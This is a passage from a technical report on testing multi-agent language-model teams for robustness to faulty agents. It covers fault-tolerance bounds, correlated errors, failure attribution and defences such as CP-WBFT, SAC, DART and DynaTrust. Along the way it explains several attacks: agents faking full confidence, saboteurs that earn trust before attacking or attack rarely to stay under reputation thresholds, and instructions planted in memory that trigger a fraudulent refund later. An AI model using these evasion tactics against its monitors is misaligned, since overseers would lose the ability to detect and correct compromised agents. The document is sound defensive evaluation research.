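Each column becomes a test condition. The budget figures are examples, and an evaluator should replace them with numbers from the real system, such as how many requests a user can submit before a rate limit applies. If nobody knows the right value, the test should cover a range. An honest mistake gets its own column, with the goal left blank.

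Chu's three levels are a convenient shorthand for what an attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker also knows the system's design, and a white-box attacker has full access, including the model's weights.

If an agent keeps memory between sessions, an attack can take effect long after the attacker has gone. Chu describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that stores an instruction hidden in a customer's attachment. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund. The two sessions look like a routine ticket and a routine refund. An evaluation that clears memory between runs can't reproduce this attack because it deletes the stored instruction.

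The number of agents is meaningful only if membership is controlled. Yang and colleagues note that when agents can join freely or create other agents, the malicious share can change during a run. A claim such as "safe with up to 20 percent malicious agents" then depends on who can add members.

### How many faults a team can survive

Distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network, offers a way to reason about this number. Its classical results give the number of participants a system needs to reach agreement when up to *f* of them are faulty. A participant with a crash fault, the mildest kind, stops running. One with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different peers.

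Both results follow from counting replies. Suppose there are *n* participants and a message can take any length of time to arrive. No participant can wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the *f* faulty ones may never reply.

With crash faults, every reply that arrives is honest, but two separate groups could still reach different decisions. Any two groups of *n* − *f* must share a member if 2(*n* − *f*) > *n*, which means *n* > 2*f*. The smallest system therefore has 2*f* + 1 members.

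With Byzantine faults, the missing replies may come from honest participants that are slow, so up to *f* of the replies that did arrive may be false. Honest replies outnumber false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so the system needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants. By these rules, a seven-agent team can survive three crashes but only two Byzantine agents.

Real systems may contain both kinds of fault, and treating every fault as Byzantine is expensive. Thambidurai and Park addressed this in *Interactive Consistency with Multiple Failure Modes* (1988), which sorts faults into three classes. A benign fault is self-evident to every honest participant, like an error message or a missed deadline. A symmetric fault gives everyone the same wrong value. An asymmetric fault gives different values to different participants. Later work usually quotes their bound as

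*N* > 2*a* + 2*s* + *b* + *r*,

where *N* is the number of participants and *a*, *s* and *b* are the numbers of asymmetric, symmetric and benign faults. The last term, *r*, is the number of rounds in which participants relay what they heard from others, and it must be at least *a*. If every fault is asymmetric and *r* equals *a*, the bound becomes *N* > 3*a*, which matches the Byzantine result.

Tolerating a benign fault requires only one extra participant here because the model assumes that messages arrive on time, so a missing message proves a fault. The crash result above requires more participants because a missing message might only be delayed.

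Suppose the coding team contains one attacker that tells the reviewer one thing and the tester another, plus two other faulty agents. The size of team it needs depends on how those two fail:

| How the other two agents fail | Bound | Smallest team |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evidently (*a* = 1, *b* = 2, *r* = 1) | *N* > 5 | 6 |
| With the same confident wrong answer to everyone (*a* = 1, *s* = 2, *r* = 1) | *N* > 7 | 8 |
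| As Byzantine agents (*a* = 3, *r* = 3) | *N* > 9 | 10 |

A team of seven agents is large enough only in the first case. If an evaluator simulates unreliable colleagues by making them time out, the tested team is within the bound, but the deployed team is outside it because its agents give confident wrong answers.

The framework's design can change the result too. If all messages go to one log that every agent reads, the attacker can't send the reviewer and the tester different messages. This makes the fault symmetric and relaying unnecessary. The bound for three symmetric faults is *N* > 6, so seven agents are enough. But the team now depends on the log, so the worksheet needs a column for an infrastructure attacker who can alter it.

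Counting faulty agents is more complicated in a sparse topology, because each agent is affected by the peers it hears from. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore uses a model that limits how many faulty neighbours each agent may have. In a star, the lead is a neighbour of every other agent, so one fault there can matter more than two elsewhere.

### Do these bounds hold for language models?

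In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits work into small tasks, gives each task to several models and takes the most common answer. They treat a model's errors as crash faults because the models aren't trying to defeat the vote, and conclude that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

The label is odd because a mistaken agent still votes, while a crashed one doesn't. In the hybrid model, a mistaken agent has a symmetric fault. The number is still right for a majority vote, since *f* + 1 correct answers outnumber *f* wrong ones. Justifying a value for *f* is harder, because errors occur at random and may occur together.

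If each of *n* agents errs independently with probability *p*, and *n* is odd, the chance that most of them are wrong is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. With a 5 percent error rate, five agents bring the chance down to about 0.12 percent and thirteen to about one in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions for their system, which adds agents up to a maximum of thirteen when the vote is close.

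This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. For correlated errors, the same paper gives an upper limit on the chance of failure of (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρp*, where *P* is the chance of failure with independent errors, *ρ* is the correlation between agents, and *p* is the error rate of a single agent. The researchers measured a correlation of about 0.08 when they used models from different families. With a 5 percent error rate, the *ρp* term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but this limit can't guarantee 3.4 errors per million.

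The paper also puts the highest tolerable correlation at about 0.99 for eleven agents. But eleven agents miss the target even with no correlation, and rearranging the paper's own limit gives a maximum of about 0.00005 for thirteen agents. Patel and colleagues do acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that every agent shares.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites an older finding by Knight and Leveson that programs written independently to the same specification can fail together. Agents with different roles can also fail together, since they may share a model family, training data or a weakness in following instructions. The paper proposes using measured correlations to choose the group of voters, rather than counting agents assumed to be independent.

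*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) describes it as unclear how the classical Byzantine guarantees carry over to language models, whose decisions are partly random and depend on their prompts. Schroeder de Witt (2025) writes in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that the trade-offs between security and performance for freely interacting agents are still unknown, especially when the agents communicate in natural language.

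In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), teams often did well with more than a third of their agents malicious, but in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, a single Byzantine agent made consensus collapse. Neither result contradicts the theorem. The bound concerns the worst possible behaviour, so a team can survive more faults when the attack is weaker. Honest agents can also check a maths answer, which helps them reject a wrong one. A team can also fail with fewer faults, because the guarantee requires honest participants to follow the protocol exactly, and a language model may not.

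The disagreement is easier to settle if one separates agreeing on an answer from checking that it is correct. Ordinary software can deliver messages, count votes and make sure that every agent sees the same record, and the classical bounds apply to that software as usual. But they don't guarantee that the recorded answer is true. If all seven agents make the same mistake about a library, they can all agree on code that doesn't work.

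Even without shared errors, a fixed *f* is hard to defend. Suppose one of seven agents is an attacker and each of the other six is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently. More than two agents, the Byzantine limit for a team of seven, are then faulty in about 34 percent of runs. An evaluator who plants one attacker therefore can't assume that the team stays within the limit.

The evaluator should therefore record the number of attackers on the worksheet separately from the honest agents' measured error rate, and note which agents could fail for the same reason. If the three programmers run on one model, a single gap in its knowledge can produce three wrong answers at once.

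## Testing with agents that are honest but wrong

An honest-but-wrong agent follows its instructions but gives incorrect output. In the coding team, the tester might misread a log and report that a login function is safe. A saboteur could send an identical report, and a defence that checks only the message couldn't distinguish the mistake from sabotage.

Many defences treat disagreement as a warning sign, which is a problem when the majority is wrong. SecMAS, the defence in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), picks the response most consistent with a large enough group of the others. Its guarantee assumes that honest agents perform well, so that their answers cluster around the correct one. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, similarly assumes that honest agents make mistakes but never very anomalous ones. On a hard question, honest agents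 may cluster around a wrong answer, and the outlier may be the only agent that is right.

The majority fairly often outvotes a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The right answer therefore lost the vote on about 14 percent of the questions.

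Discussion doesn't reliably correct an agent that is honest but wrong. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models that discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at least one member could answer 47.5 percent of the questions, but the teams got 28 percent right. Telling the team which member was the expert on each question raised their score to 36 percent.

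In a separate experiment, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking of survival equipment and told it to sabotage the team. The agent did little damage. Pappu and colleagues suggest that agents tend to compromise, which dilutes the influence of saboteurs and experts alike. They haven't shown that this is the cause, but if it is, evaluators who test only with saboteurs will count the tendency as a strength and won't see that it also reduces experts' influence.

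### How often teams fail with no attacker

The best-known catalogue of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to a summary by Patel and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 types, including poor coordination and inadequate checking of results.

A follow-up, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), looks more closely at what happens during discussion. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding and other fields, using open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Nobody attacked the teams, but 3,543 runs (49 percent) ended with a wrong result.

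That figure depends heavily on the models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate for deployed systems. The comparison between failed and successful runs is more useful. Of 500 successful runs, 91 percent contained at least one error, and reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successful and failed runs. The difference was in whether the team recovered. Agents kept a mistaken view of the problem in 60 percent of failed runs but only 8 percent of successful ones.

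A defence that treats stubbornness as evidence of malice would therefore flag many honest agents. It might also do harm by acting on every error, since teams often correct their own errors.

When Pitre and colleagues went from three agents to seven on the same questions, the failure rate didn't fall significantly, and teams suppressed correct minority answers more often. Letting agents retrieve documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent on questions that require combining several facts.

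Teams can also fail when there is no correct answer to find. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the team had to agree on one of those starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent gained from a particular result. Across 600 runs without an attacker, 41.6 percent ended in a valid agreement, and most of the others ran out of time. The rate of valid agreement was 67.4 percent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen.

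Qwen3-14B teams also agreed less often when their instructions warned that attackers might be present. They agreed in 59.1 percent of runs with the warning and 75.4 percent when the instructions didn't mention attackers. Some defences include such a warning, so an evaluator should test the team with and without it when there is no attack. Otherwise, the evaluator will attribute damage from the warning to the attacker.

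These were small models playing an artificial game, and stronger models may agree more easily, but evaluations still need a baseline measured without an attack. If a team fails to agree in a third of baseline runs, an attack that appears to block agreement in 40 percent of runs has added only about seven percentage points.

### Agents that make the same mistake

Honest mistakes do the most damage when several agents share them. If three honest agents in a seven-agent team already hold the same wrong answer, one attacker can give that answer a majority without persuading anyone.

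Shared mistakes are common even among models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of results and 42 percent on another. Both rates were about double the baseline predictions or higher. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On questions about Colombian law, the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

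One way to describe this is to convert a group of agents into an equivalent number of independent ones. If the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of *φ*, then *n* agents are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, the seven agents in the coding team would be worth about 2.1. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, whereas independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure.

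An average correlation can still hide a lot. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. Two very different teams fit this description:

| | Share of questions with no agent wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Team B | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

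Every pair of agents has the same correlation in both teams, but the vote is right three times as often in Team A. Team A also has questions that none of its agents answers correctly, so no method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems are not many, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. Still, an evaluator who has the agents' answers can count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from pairs.

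### Tracing a failure to an agent

In a planted-attacker test, the experimenter already knows which agent was at fault, but after an honest failure somebody has to work it out. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which tests whether a language model can identify the responsible agent and the step where the run went wrong.

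In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a follow-up to Who&When. They collected 380 runs from three agent systems, of which 220 failed, and recorded everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. Who&When contains only the agents' outputs, and the researchers judged that at least 21 percent of its 184 failures can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone.

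A language-model agent that could search the full records and was given the task's correct answer named the responsible component in 65.9 percent of failures and the decisive step in 30.3 percent. Without the correct answer, which a live system wouldn't have, the figures fell to 59.1 and 26.1 percent. Rerunning the system from a suspected step helped only slightly. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* still found that every method it compared was markedly worse at finding the decisive step than at finding the responsible agent.

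Human experts don't always agree either. In the first round of labelling, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The experts settled uncertain cases by discussion.

Assigning blame is difficult partly because it depends on the rule used. Chen and colleagues assign blame at the point where failure became inevitable. If a programmer invents a library function and the reviewer, whose job is to catch such errors, approves the code, the reviewer is responsible, though under a different rule the programmer would be. An evaluator should therefore state the rule before labelling any runs, and shouldn't treat an AI judge's labels as the truth when scoring a defence.

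### Ways to create honest mistakes

An evaluator can wait for natural errors or produce them deliberately. Each method makes some part of the test less realistic.

| Method | Example in the coding team | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Run one programmer on an older model | Mistakes come with a different writing style, and may differ from those of strong models |
| Missing information | Give the reviewer an outdated specification | The agent may notice the gap and ask for help, and the experimenter chooses what is missing |
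| Injected error | Change a number in the tester's report | The error may not fit the text around it |
| Natural error | Collect runs in which an agent made a mistake by itself | Labels are uncertain, and the evaluator can't set the error rate |

A weaker model is the easiest choice for the honest but wrong agent, but it can bring back the signature problem. If the weaker model writes shorter or clumsier messages, a defence may learn to detect that model instead of its mistakes. The results on correlated errors suggest that a team with one weak model may also have fewer shared errors than a team of equally strong models, because accurate models share more of their mistakes.

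Capable agents make mistakes when they lack information. In one task used by Pappu and colleagues, the facts all agents share point to the wrong candidate in an election, and each agent also has private facts about one candidate. The team can find the right answer only by combining the private facts. Each agent can reason correctly from what it knows and still be wrong, much like a programmer who hasn't seen a change to the specification.

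Injected errors give the experimenter more control. In 2024, an early study of resilience to faulty agents either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make mistakes or inserted errors into its messages at a chosen rate. Teams with a hierarchy lost the least performance. An agent with rewritten instructions is still a kind of saboteur. Inserting errors into messages leaves the agent's instructions intact, but the errors may contradict the agent's earlier reasoning.

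Jo simulated malicious agents by inserting advertisements into their answers and altering numbers at random. Honest mistakes don't usually include advertisements, so a defence that works against these agents may still fail against a plausible wrong answer.

*ReCast* (2026) reports that the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, come from runs that originally succeeded. The builders injected one error into each run and kept only the cases that then failed. This establishes what caused each failure, but it leaves out every mistake from which the agents recovered.

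Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a method could find the injected error without comparing steps of the run. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs from one of the benchmark's agent systems and in 95 percent of runs from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the faulty step in 59 percent of runs from the first system.

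That first system contained an even simpler clue. The injection process left no recorded reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the fault 99.7 percent of the time. Judges trained on these labels also scored close to 100 percent. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with ordinary reasoning, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

They also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures. The table shows how often each method identified the first faulty turn.

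| Method | 108 injected errors | 55 natural errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| Classifier on a model's internal state | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because about two thirds of the errors are injected. If half were injected, GPT-4.1 would lead by 51 to 43 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would take first place from the classifier on internal states.

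The comparison mixes the type of error with the type of task, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the failures in agent tasks were natural. Within the agent tasks, the difference between injected and natural errors shrank to about 9 to 13 points for the two classifiers and was no longer statistically clear. In a larger sample of 468 agent failures, though, the words of a turn helped a classifier find injected errors but not natural ones. An evaluator who uses both kinds of error should report results for each separately, since a combined score depends on the proportion of each.

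### When the sender reports its own confidence

A defence could give more weight to agents that are likely to be right, instead of judging which agents are malicious. The 2025 paper *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* does this with a method called CP-WBFT. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour has higher confidence. At the end, the team chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

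In one version of the method, the agent states its confidence in words. In another, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations, which requires access to the model. The paper reports that the method can tolerate six malicious agents out of seven, compared with the classical limit of two.

The paper's appendix shows that these agents were weaker models. In the version with stated confidence, honest agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and "malicious" ones on GPT-3.5-turbo. In the other version, they ran on LLaMA 3.1 and LLaMA 3 respectively, both with 8 billion parameters. In the listed prompts, every agent was instructed to answer helpfully, and none was instructed to mislead. In this report's terms, the six agents were honest but often wrong.

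In a preliminary experiment without the confidence method, seven fully connected agents answered ten maths questions, and 62.86 percent of their first answers (44 of 70) were correct. The one honest agent could have given at most ten of these, so the six malicious agents gave at least 34 correct answers out of 60.

The choice of questions also helped. The researchers selected ten questions per task to separate the strong model from the weak one. In the version that reads activations, initial accuracy was exactly one in seven, as it would be if the strong agent were always right and the other six always wrong. After discussion in a fully connected network, all seven agents answered every question correctly.

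This result shows that when agents are honestly mistaken, a classifier that recognises the one reliable agent can help the others correct themselves. It doesn't show that a team can withstand six saboteurs, who would have an incentive to claim full confidence. Even when no agent lied, stated confidence was much less dependable than activations. On questions that test whether a model refuses harmless requests, using stated confidence raised accuracy only from 25.7 to 30 percent in the fully connected network and lowered accuracy in three of the seven arrangements tested.

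### When the receiver does the scoring

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) added an agent that lies about its confidence. Their main test has four strong agents, two weak agents and one adversary. The weak agents follow the same procedure as the strong ones. The adversary sends an answer that a weak model gave to a different question, and claims a confidence of 1.0.

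CP-WBFT has little protection against this. Any agent with less than full confidence adopts the adversary's answer if it receives the adversary's messages, and in a fully connected network every agent receives them.

The researchers' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores the sender's confidence. In each round, an agent:

1. solves the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1;
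2. scores each neighbour's answer in the same way;
3. discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own;
4. writes a new answer using the ones that remain.

The next table gives the results for fully connected networks after six rounds. The accuracy of individual agents includes the adversary's answers, so it can't exceed about 86 percent if the adversary is always wrong.

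| Questions and models (weak, strong) | Method | Agents right before | Agents right after | Team vote right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini) | CP-WBFT | 52.7% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| | SAC | 53.7% | 54.1% | 80.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | CP-WBFT | 69.0% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| | SAC | 69.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Five full commonsense benchmarks (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B) | CP-WBFT | 46.7% | 34.7% | 38.2% |
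| | SAC | 46.9% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

The drop from 69.0 to 14.3 percent is the most striking result, but it comes from 30 questions. The team's vote was right on 5 of them with CP-WBFT and 25 with SAC. Considering sampling error alone, the true rates are about 7 to 34 percent for CP-WBFT and 66 to 93 percent for SAC. The difference is therefore real for this kind of question, but its size is uncertain. On the full benchmarks, with smaller models, CP-WBFT lost 12 percentage points instead of 55.

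One lying agent thus did more damage to CP-WBFT than six "malicious" agents did in the original paper. The models and questions differ, but the result is easy to explain. The original agents were bad at the task but reported their confidence as instructed, while the lying agent targeted the confidence signal that the defence relies on.

SAC's own results also depend on how it was tested. The adversary gives the answer to a different question, so an agent that solves the original question for itself can usually reject it. In a smaller experiment with 30 maths problems, Lee and colleagues started with four strong agents, two weak agents and one adversary, then replaced the weak agents with two more adversaries. SAC's vote was right on 25 problems before the change and 28 after it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that this adversary is harder to handle than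 an honest weak model.

The researchers also set *F* to 3, the exact number of weak and adversarial agents in the team, which a real operator wouldn't know. They acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary and only teams of seven or nine agents.

Scoring by the receiver works only if the receiver can recognise a right answer. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent could score correct answers low, discard them and remain wrong. This problem is more serious when agents share errors. The four strong agents run on the same model, so a misconception in it could lead all four to prefer the same wrong answer and discard a weak agent's correct one. None of the paper's measures counts how often this happened.

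SAC has one advantage over permanent isolation. It discards answers rather than agents, so an agent that is wrong in one round can still contribute in the next. Its drawback is the computation it requires. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in every round, so seven agents make 91 calls per question over six rounds. On the commonsense questions in the table's middle rows, SAC's vote was right about as often as a single strong agent had been before any discussion, so an evaluator should include that agent as a baseline.

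### Adding honest mistakes to a test

For the coding team, an evaluator can first give each agent its usual tasks with no attacker and no defence. This measures the error rate for each role and shows which agents fail on the same tasks. Running the tasks again with the defence on shows how much harm the defence itself causes, including harm from any warning about attackers.

The evaluator then needs to find tasks on which only one agent is right. For example, the three programmers might all misremember how a library handles expired passwords, and only the tester notices. The evaluator can resume the run from that point with the defence on and record whether the tester's report still reaches the lead. If natural cases are too rare, the evaluator can create more by giving the current documentation only to the tester.

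To separate error from malice, the evaluator can save a wrong message from an honest run and have a planted attacker send the same message in another run. The task and the earlier conversation should be the same, so that any difference must come from what the agents do afterwards. In the honest run, the evaluator can then supply a failing test result and see whether the agent corrects itself. The response is evidence of whether an agent is honest but not proof, because an attacker can pretend to accept a correction and an honest agent may ignore one.

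## Testing with agents that are compromised only some of the time

An intermittently compromised agent behaves normally most of the time and maliciously at some moments or on some inputs. In the coding team, this could happen in three ways:

- A turncoat earns trust before it attacks. One programmer delivers forty good changes, and the reviewer stops reading its work closely. The forty-first change contains a back door.
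- An occasional saboteur attacks rarely or selectively, for example in one change out of twenty or only in changes to the login code.
- A carrier is an honest agent with hostile content in its memory. A programmer saves a note from a hostile web page, and weeks later the note leads it to install a malicious package.

The standard test can't show any of these faults, because the team resets after three rounds on a single question. A turncoat has no time to earn trust, and a carrier never reaches a later task. An occasional saboteur that attacks at random in 5 percent of its messages would send a hostile message in only 14 percent of runs (1 − 0.95³). The evaluator would need 59 messages for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack, or 299 if the agent attacked in 1 percent of its messages.

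A longer test has four settings to vary:

| Setting | What it controls | Possible values for the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | When the attacks begin | First task, after 20 tasks, after 100 tasks |
| Frequency | How many opportunities the agent uses | 100, 20, 5 and 1 percent |
| Trigger | What sets off an attack | Chance, a change to the login code, an urgent release |
| Duration | How long the attacks continue | One change, ten changes in a row, the rest of the run |

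Each attacked run needs a matching run in which the same agent never attacks. Honest agents also need to receive the inputs that trigger the attack. For example, if only the saboteur ever edits the login code, a defence can score well by flagging every agent that edits it.

### Attackers that wait

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests agents that start corrupting their outputs partway through a simulation, and do so at different frequencies. Its system assigns tasks partly by reputation. The simulation ran for 150 rounds, each a whole task, with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The malicious agents worked normally until round 30. After that, one corrupted all its outputs, and DART isolated it within 2 rounds. The other two corrupted 70 and 60 percent of their outputs and lasted 11 and 20 rounds, respectively. DART isolated no honest agents.

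Even the mildest of these attackers corrupted tasks often. DART gives each task an anomaly score between 0 and 1 and isolates an agent when the average over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. If a corrupted task scores 1 and a good one scores 0, three corrupted tasks out of five average only 0.6, so DART isolates an agent only when at least four are corrupted. An agent that corrupts 60 percent of its tasks at random reaches that threshold in 34 percent of five-task windows, compared with about 3 windows out of 100,000 for an agent that corrupts 5 percent.

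Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understood the rule could space out its attacks to stay below the threshold. An agent that sabotages only occasionally would stay below it even without knowing the rule.

Changing the settings trades detection speed against false alarms. Averaging over 20 tasks instead of 3 raised the detection delay from 6 rounds to 48. A threshold of 0.35 cut the delay to about 7 rounds but falsely isolated 13 percent of honest agents.

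The delayed onset may also have mattered less than it appears. The agent that corrupted everything waited 30 rounds before attacking, but its reputation at that point was 0.50, the neutral value every agent starts with, so it had gained no trust to exploit. An evaluator who delays the onset should check that the agent's reputation has risen before the attack begins.

A late attack is especially effective if the defence measures trust only once. In one version of the defence in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner scores agents on warm-up questions with known answers, then freezes the level of trust in each agent. A turncoat that waits until the warm-up ends keeps its influence for the rest of the run. Another version updates trust on a random 20 percent of later questions. These checks would expose a turncoat that attacks constantly, but a saboteur that attacks on 5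 percent of questions would attack on a checked one only about once in every hundred questions.

### How a trust score rises and falls

Designers of wireless networks faced this problem long before language models. In 2006, Sun, Han and colleagues studied attacks on the trust scores that devices give one another, in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* and a companion paper, *Attacks on trust evaluation in distributed networks*. In an on-off attack, a malicious device alternates between good and bad behaviour so that it stays trusted while doing harm. One defence, described in *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks*, counts a device's past misbehaviour against it when calculating its trust score.

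*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language-model agents. A small model first screens each instruction one agent sends another. If the instruction looks harmful or ambiguous, a jury of other agents votes on whether to block it, and votes from trusted, confident jurors count for more. The verdict then changes how much the system trusts the sender.

DynaTrust represents that trust as a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible level of reliability is, given the agent's record. It has two parameters, α for good acts and β for bad ones, and the trust score is its mean:

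trust = α / (α + β).

A safe act adds *ω* to α, and an unsafe act adds *ω*Ψ to β. The weight *ω* is larger for more critical tasks. The penalty Ψ is much greater than 1, so trust falls faster than it rises. When the trust score drops below 0.3, DynaTrust isolates the agent and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of the old memory.

This formula shows why tests should account for when an agent starts attacking. Suppose α and β both start at 1, ω is 1 and Ψ is 10. If an agent behaves well 20 times and then attacks every time, its score falls below 0.3 after 5 detected attacks. If it behaves well 100 times first, its score falls below 0.3 after 24 detected attacks.

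To test DynaTrust, the researchers made some of the coding agents in four multi-agent frameworks malicious on certain inputs. They used five ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval for every attack based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The next table gives averages over the four frameworks and five language models. Zero-Trust isolates an agent after a single failed check. The count of blocked attacks excludes those the underlying model refused by itself.

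| Defence | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero-Trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7 percent of attacks.

Most of DynaTrust's advantage comes from parts of the system other than the trust scores it updates from past behaviour. Without those scores, the system still blocked about 80 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6 percent of benign tasks, averaged over the same 20 combinations. Adding the scores raised the share of attacks blocked by about 12 percentage points and removed roughly two thirds of the false alarms.

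The test also covers only a narrow range of intermittent attacks. About one input in six was an attack, which is frequent for an agent that is trying to stay hidden. The harmful requests differed in subject from the programming tasks, so the results don't show whether DynaTrust can distinguish a planted bug from an accidental one.

The trust score can react slowly. In a longer example with 20 attacks over 100 turns, trust dropped after an attack and partly recovered during normal work, and DynaTrust didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. The jury could still block individual instructions before then.

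### When the saboteur has the better score

Suppose a team marks every message as right or wrong and gives both the same weight, so Ψ is 1. It starts each agent with α = β = 1, a uniform prior over reliability. After 100 messages, an honest agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time scores 91/102, or about 0.89. A saboteur that attacks in 5 percent of its messages and is otherwise always right scores 96/102, or about 0.94, so any cut-off high enough to remove it also removes the honest agent.

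A harsher penalty doesn't help:

| Penalty Ψ | Honest agent, wrong in 10 messages | Saboteur, attacks in 5 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Changing the penalty doesn't change which agent is trusted more, because the penalty multiplies both agents' bad marks by the same number. With DynaTrust's cut-off of 0.3, a penalty of 25 would isolate the honest agent and keep the saboteur, while a penalty of 50 would isolate both.

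The example favors the saboteur because it assumes that the agent makes no mistakes besides the sabotage. If a hijacked programmer also errs in 10 percent of its other messages, it collects 14.5 bad marks on average instead of 5, and its score falls to about 0.85. It is still hard to distinguish from an honest agent. A rule that flags any agent with at least 13 bad marks would catch about 71 percent of such saboteurs, but it would also flag 20 percent of honest agents.

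DynaTrust gives bad marks for unsafe instructions rather than wrong answers, so an ordinary bug doesn't necessarily lower an agent's trust. An honest agent's trust depends more on how often the checks mistake its messages for unsafe ones. When the jury worked alone, it wrongly flagged between 10 and 22 percent of benign tasks, so an honest agent could realistically get 10 bad marks in 100.

Weighting each act by its severity can separate the agents. If a back door counted fifty times as much as an ordinary bug, the saboteur would score 0.28 and the honest agent would keep its 0.89. But somebody has to recognise the back door first. Severity weighting is more useful when the harm is discovered later, for example in a security review, and the team can then correct the score.

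*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) makes trust in an agent depend on the skill a task requires, which can also help distinguish a saboteur from an honest agent. Suppose 10 of the 100 messages concern the login code, and all five attacks are among them. With a separate score for login code, the saboteur gets 6/12, or 0.50, while an honest agent with one mistake there gets 10/12, or 0.83. But ten messages are little evidence, and an honest agent that is weak at login code would look just like the saboteur.

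Older research also looked for ways to forgive honest errors. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) examines redemption schemes, which let a device regain trust after bad behaviour. The paper identifies weaknesses in existing schemes, proposes one that tries to tell temporary errors from disguised malicious behaviour, and tests it in a simulated sensor network.

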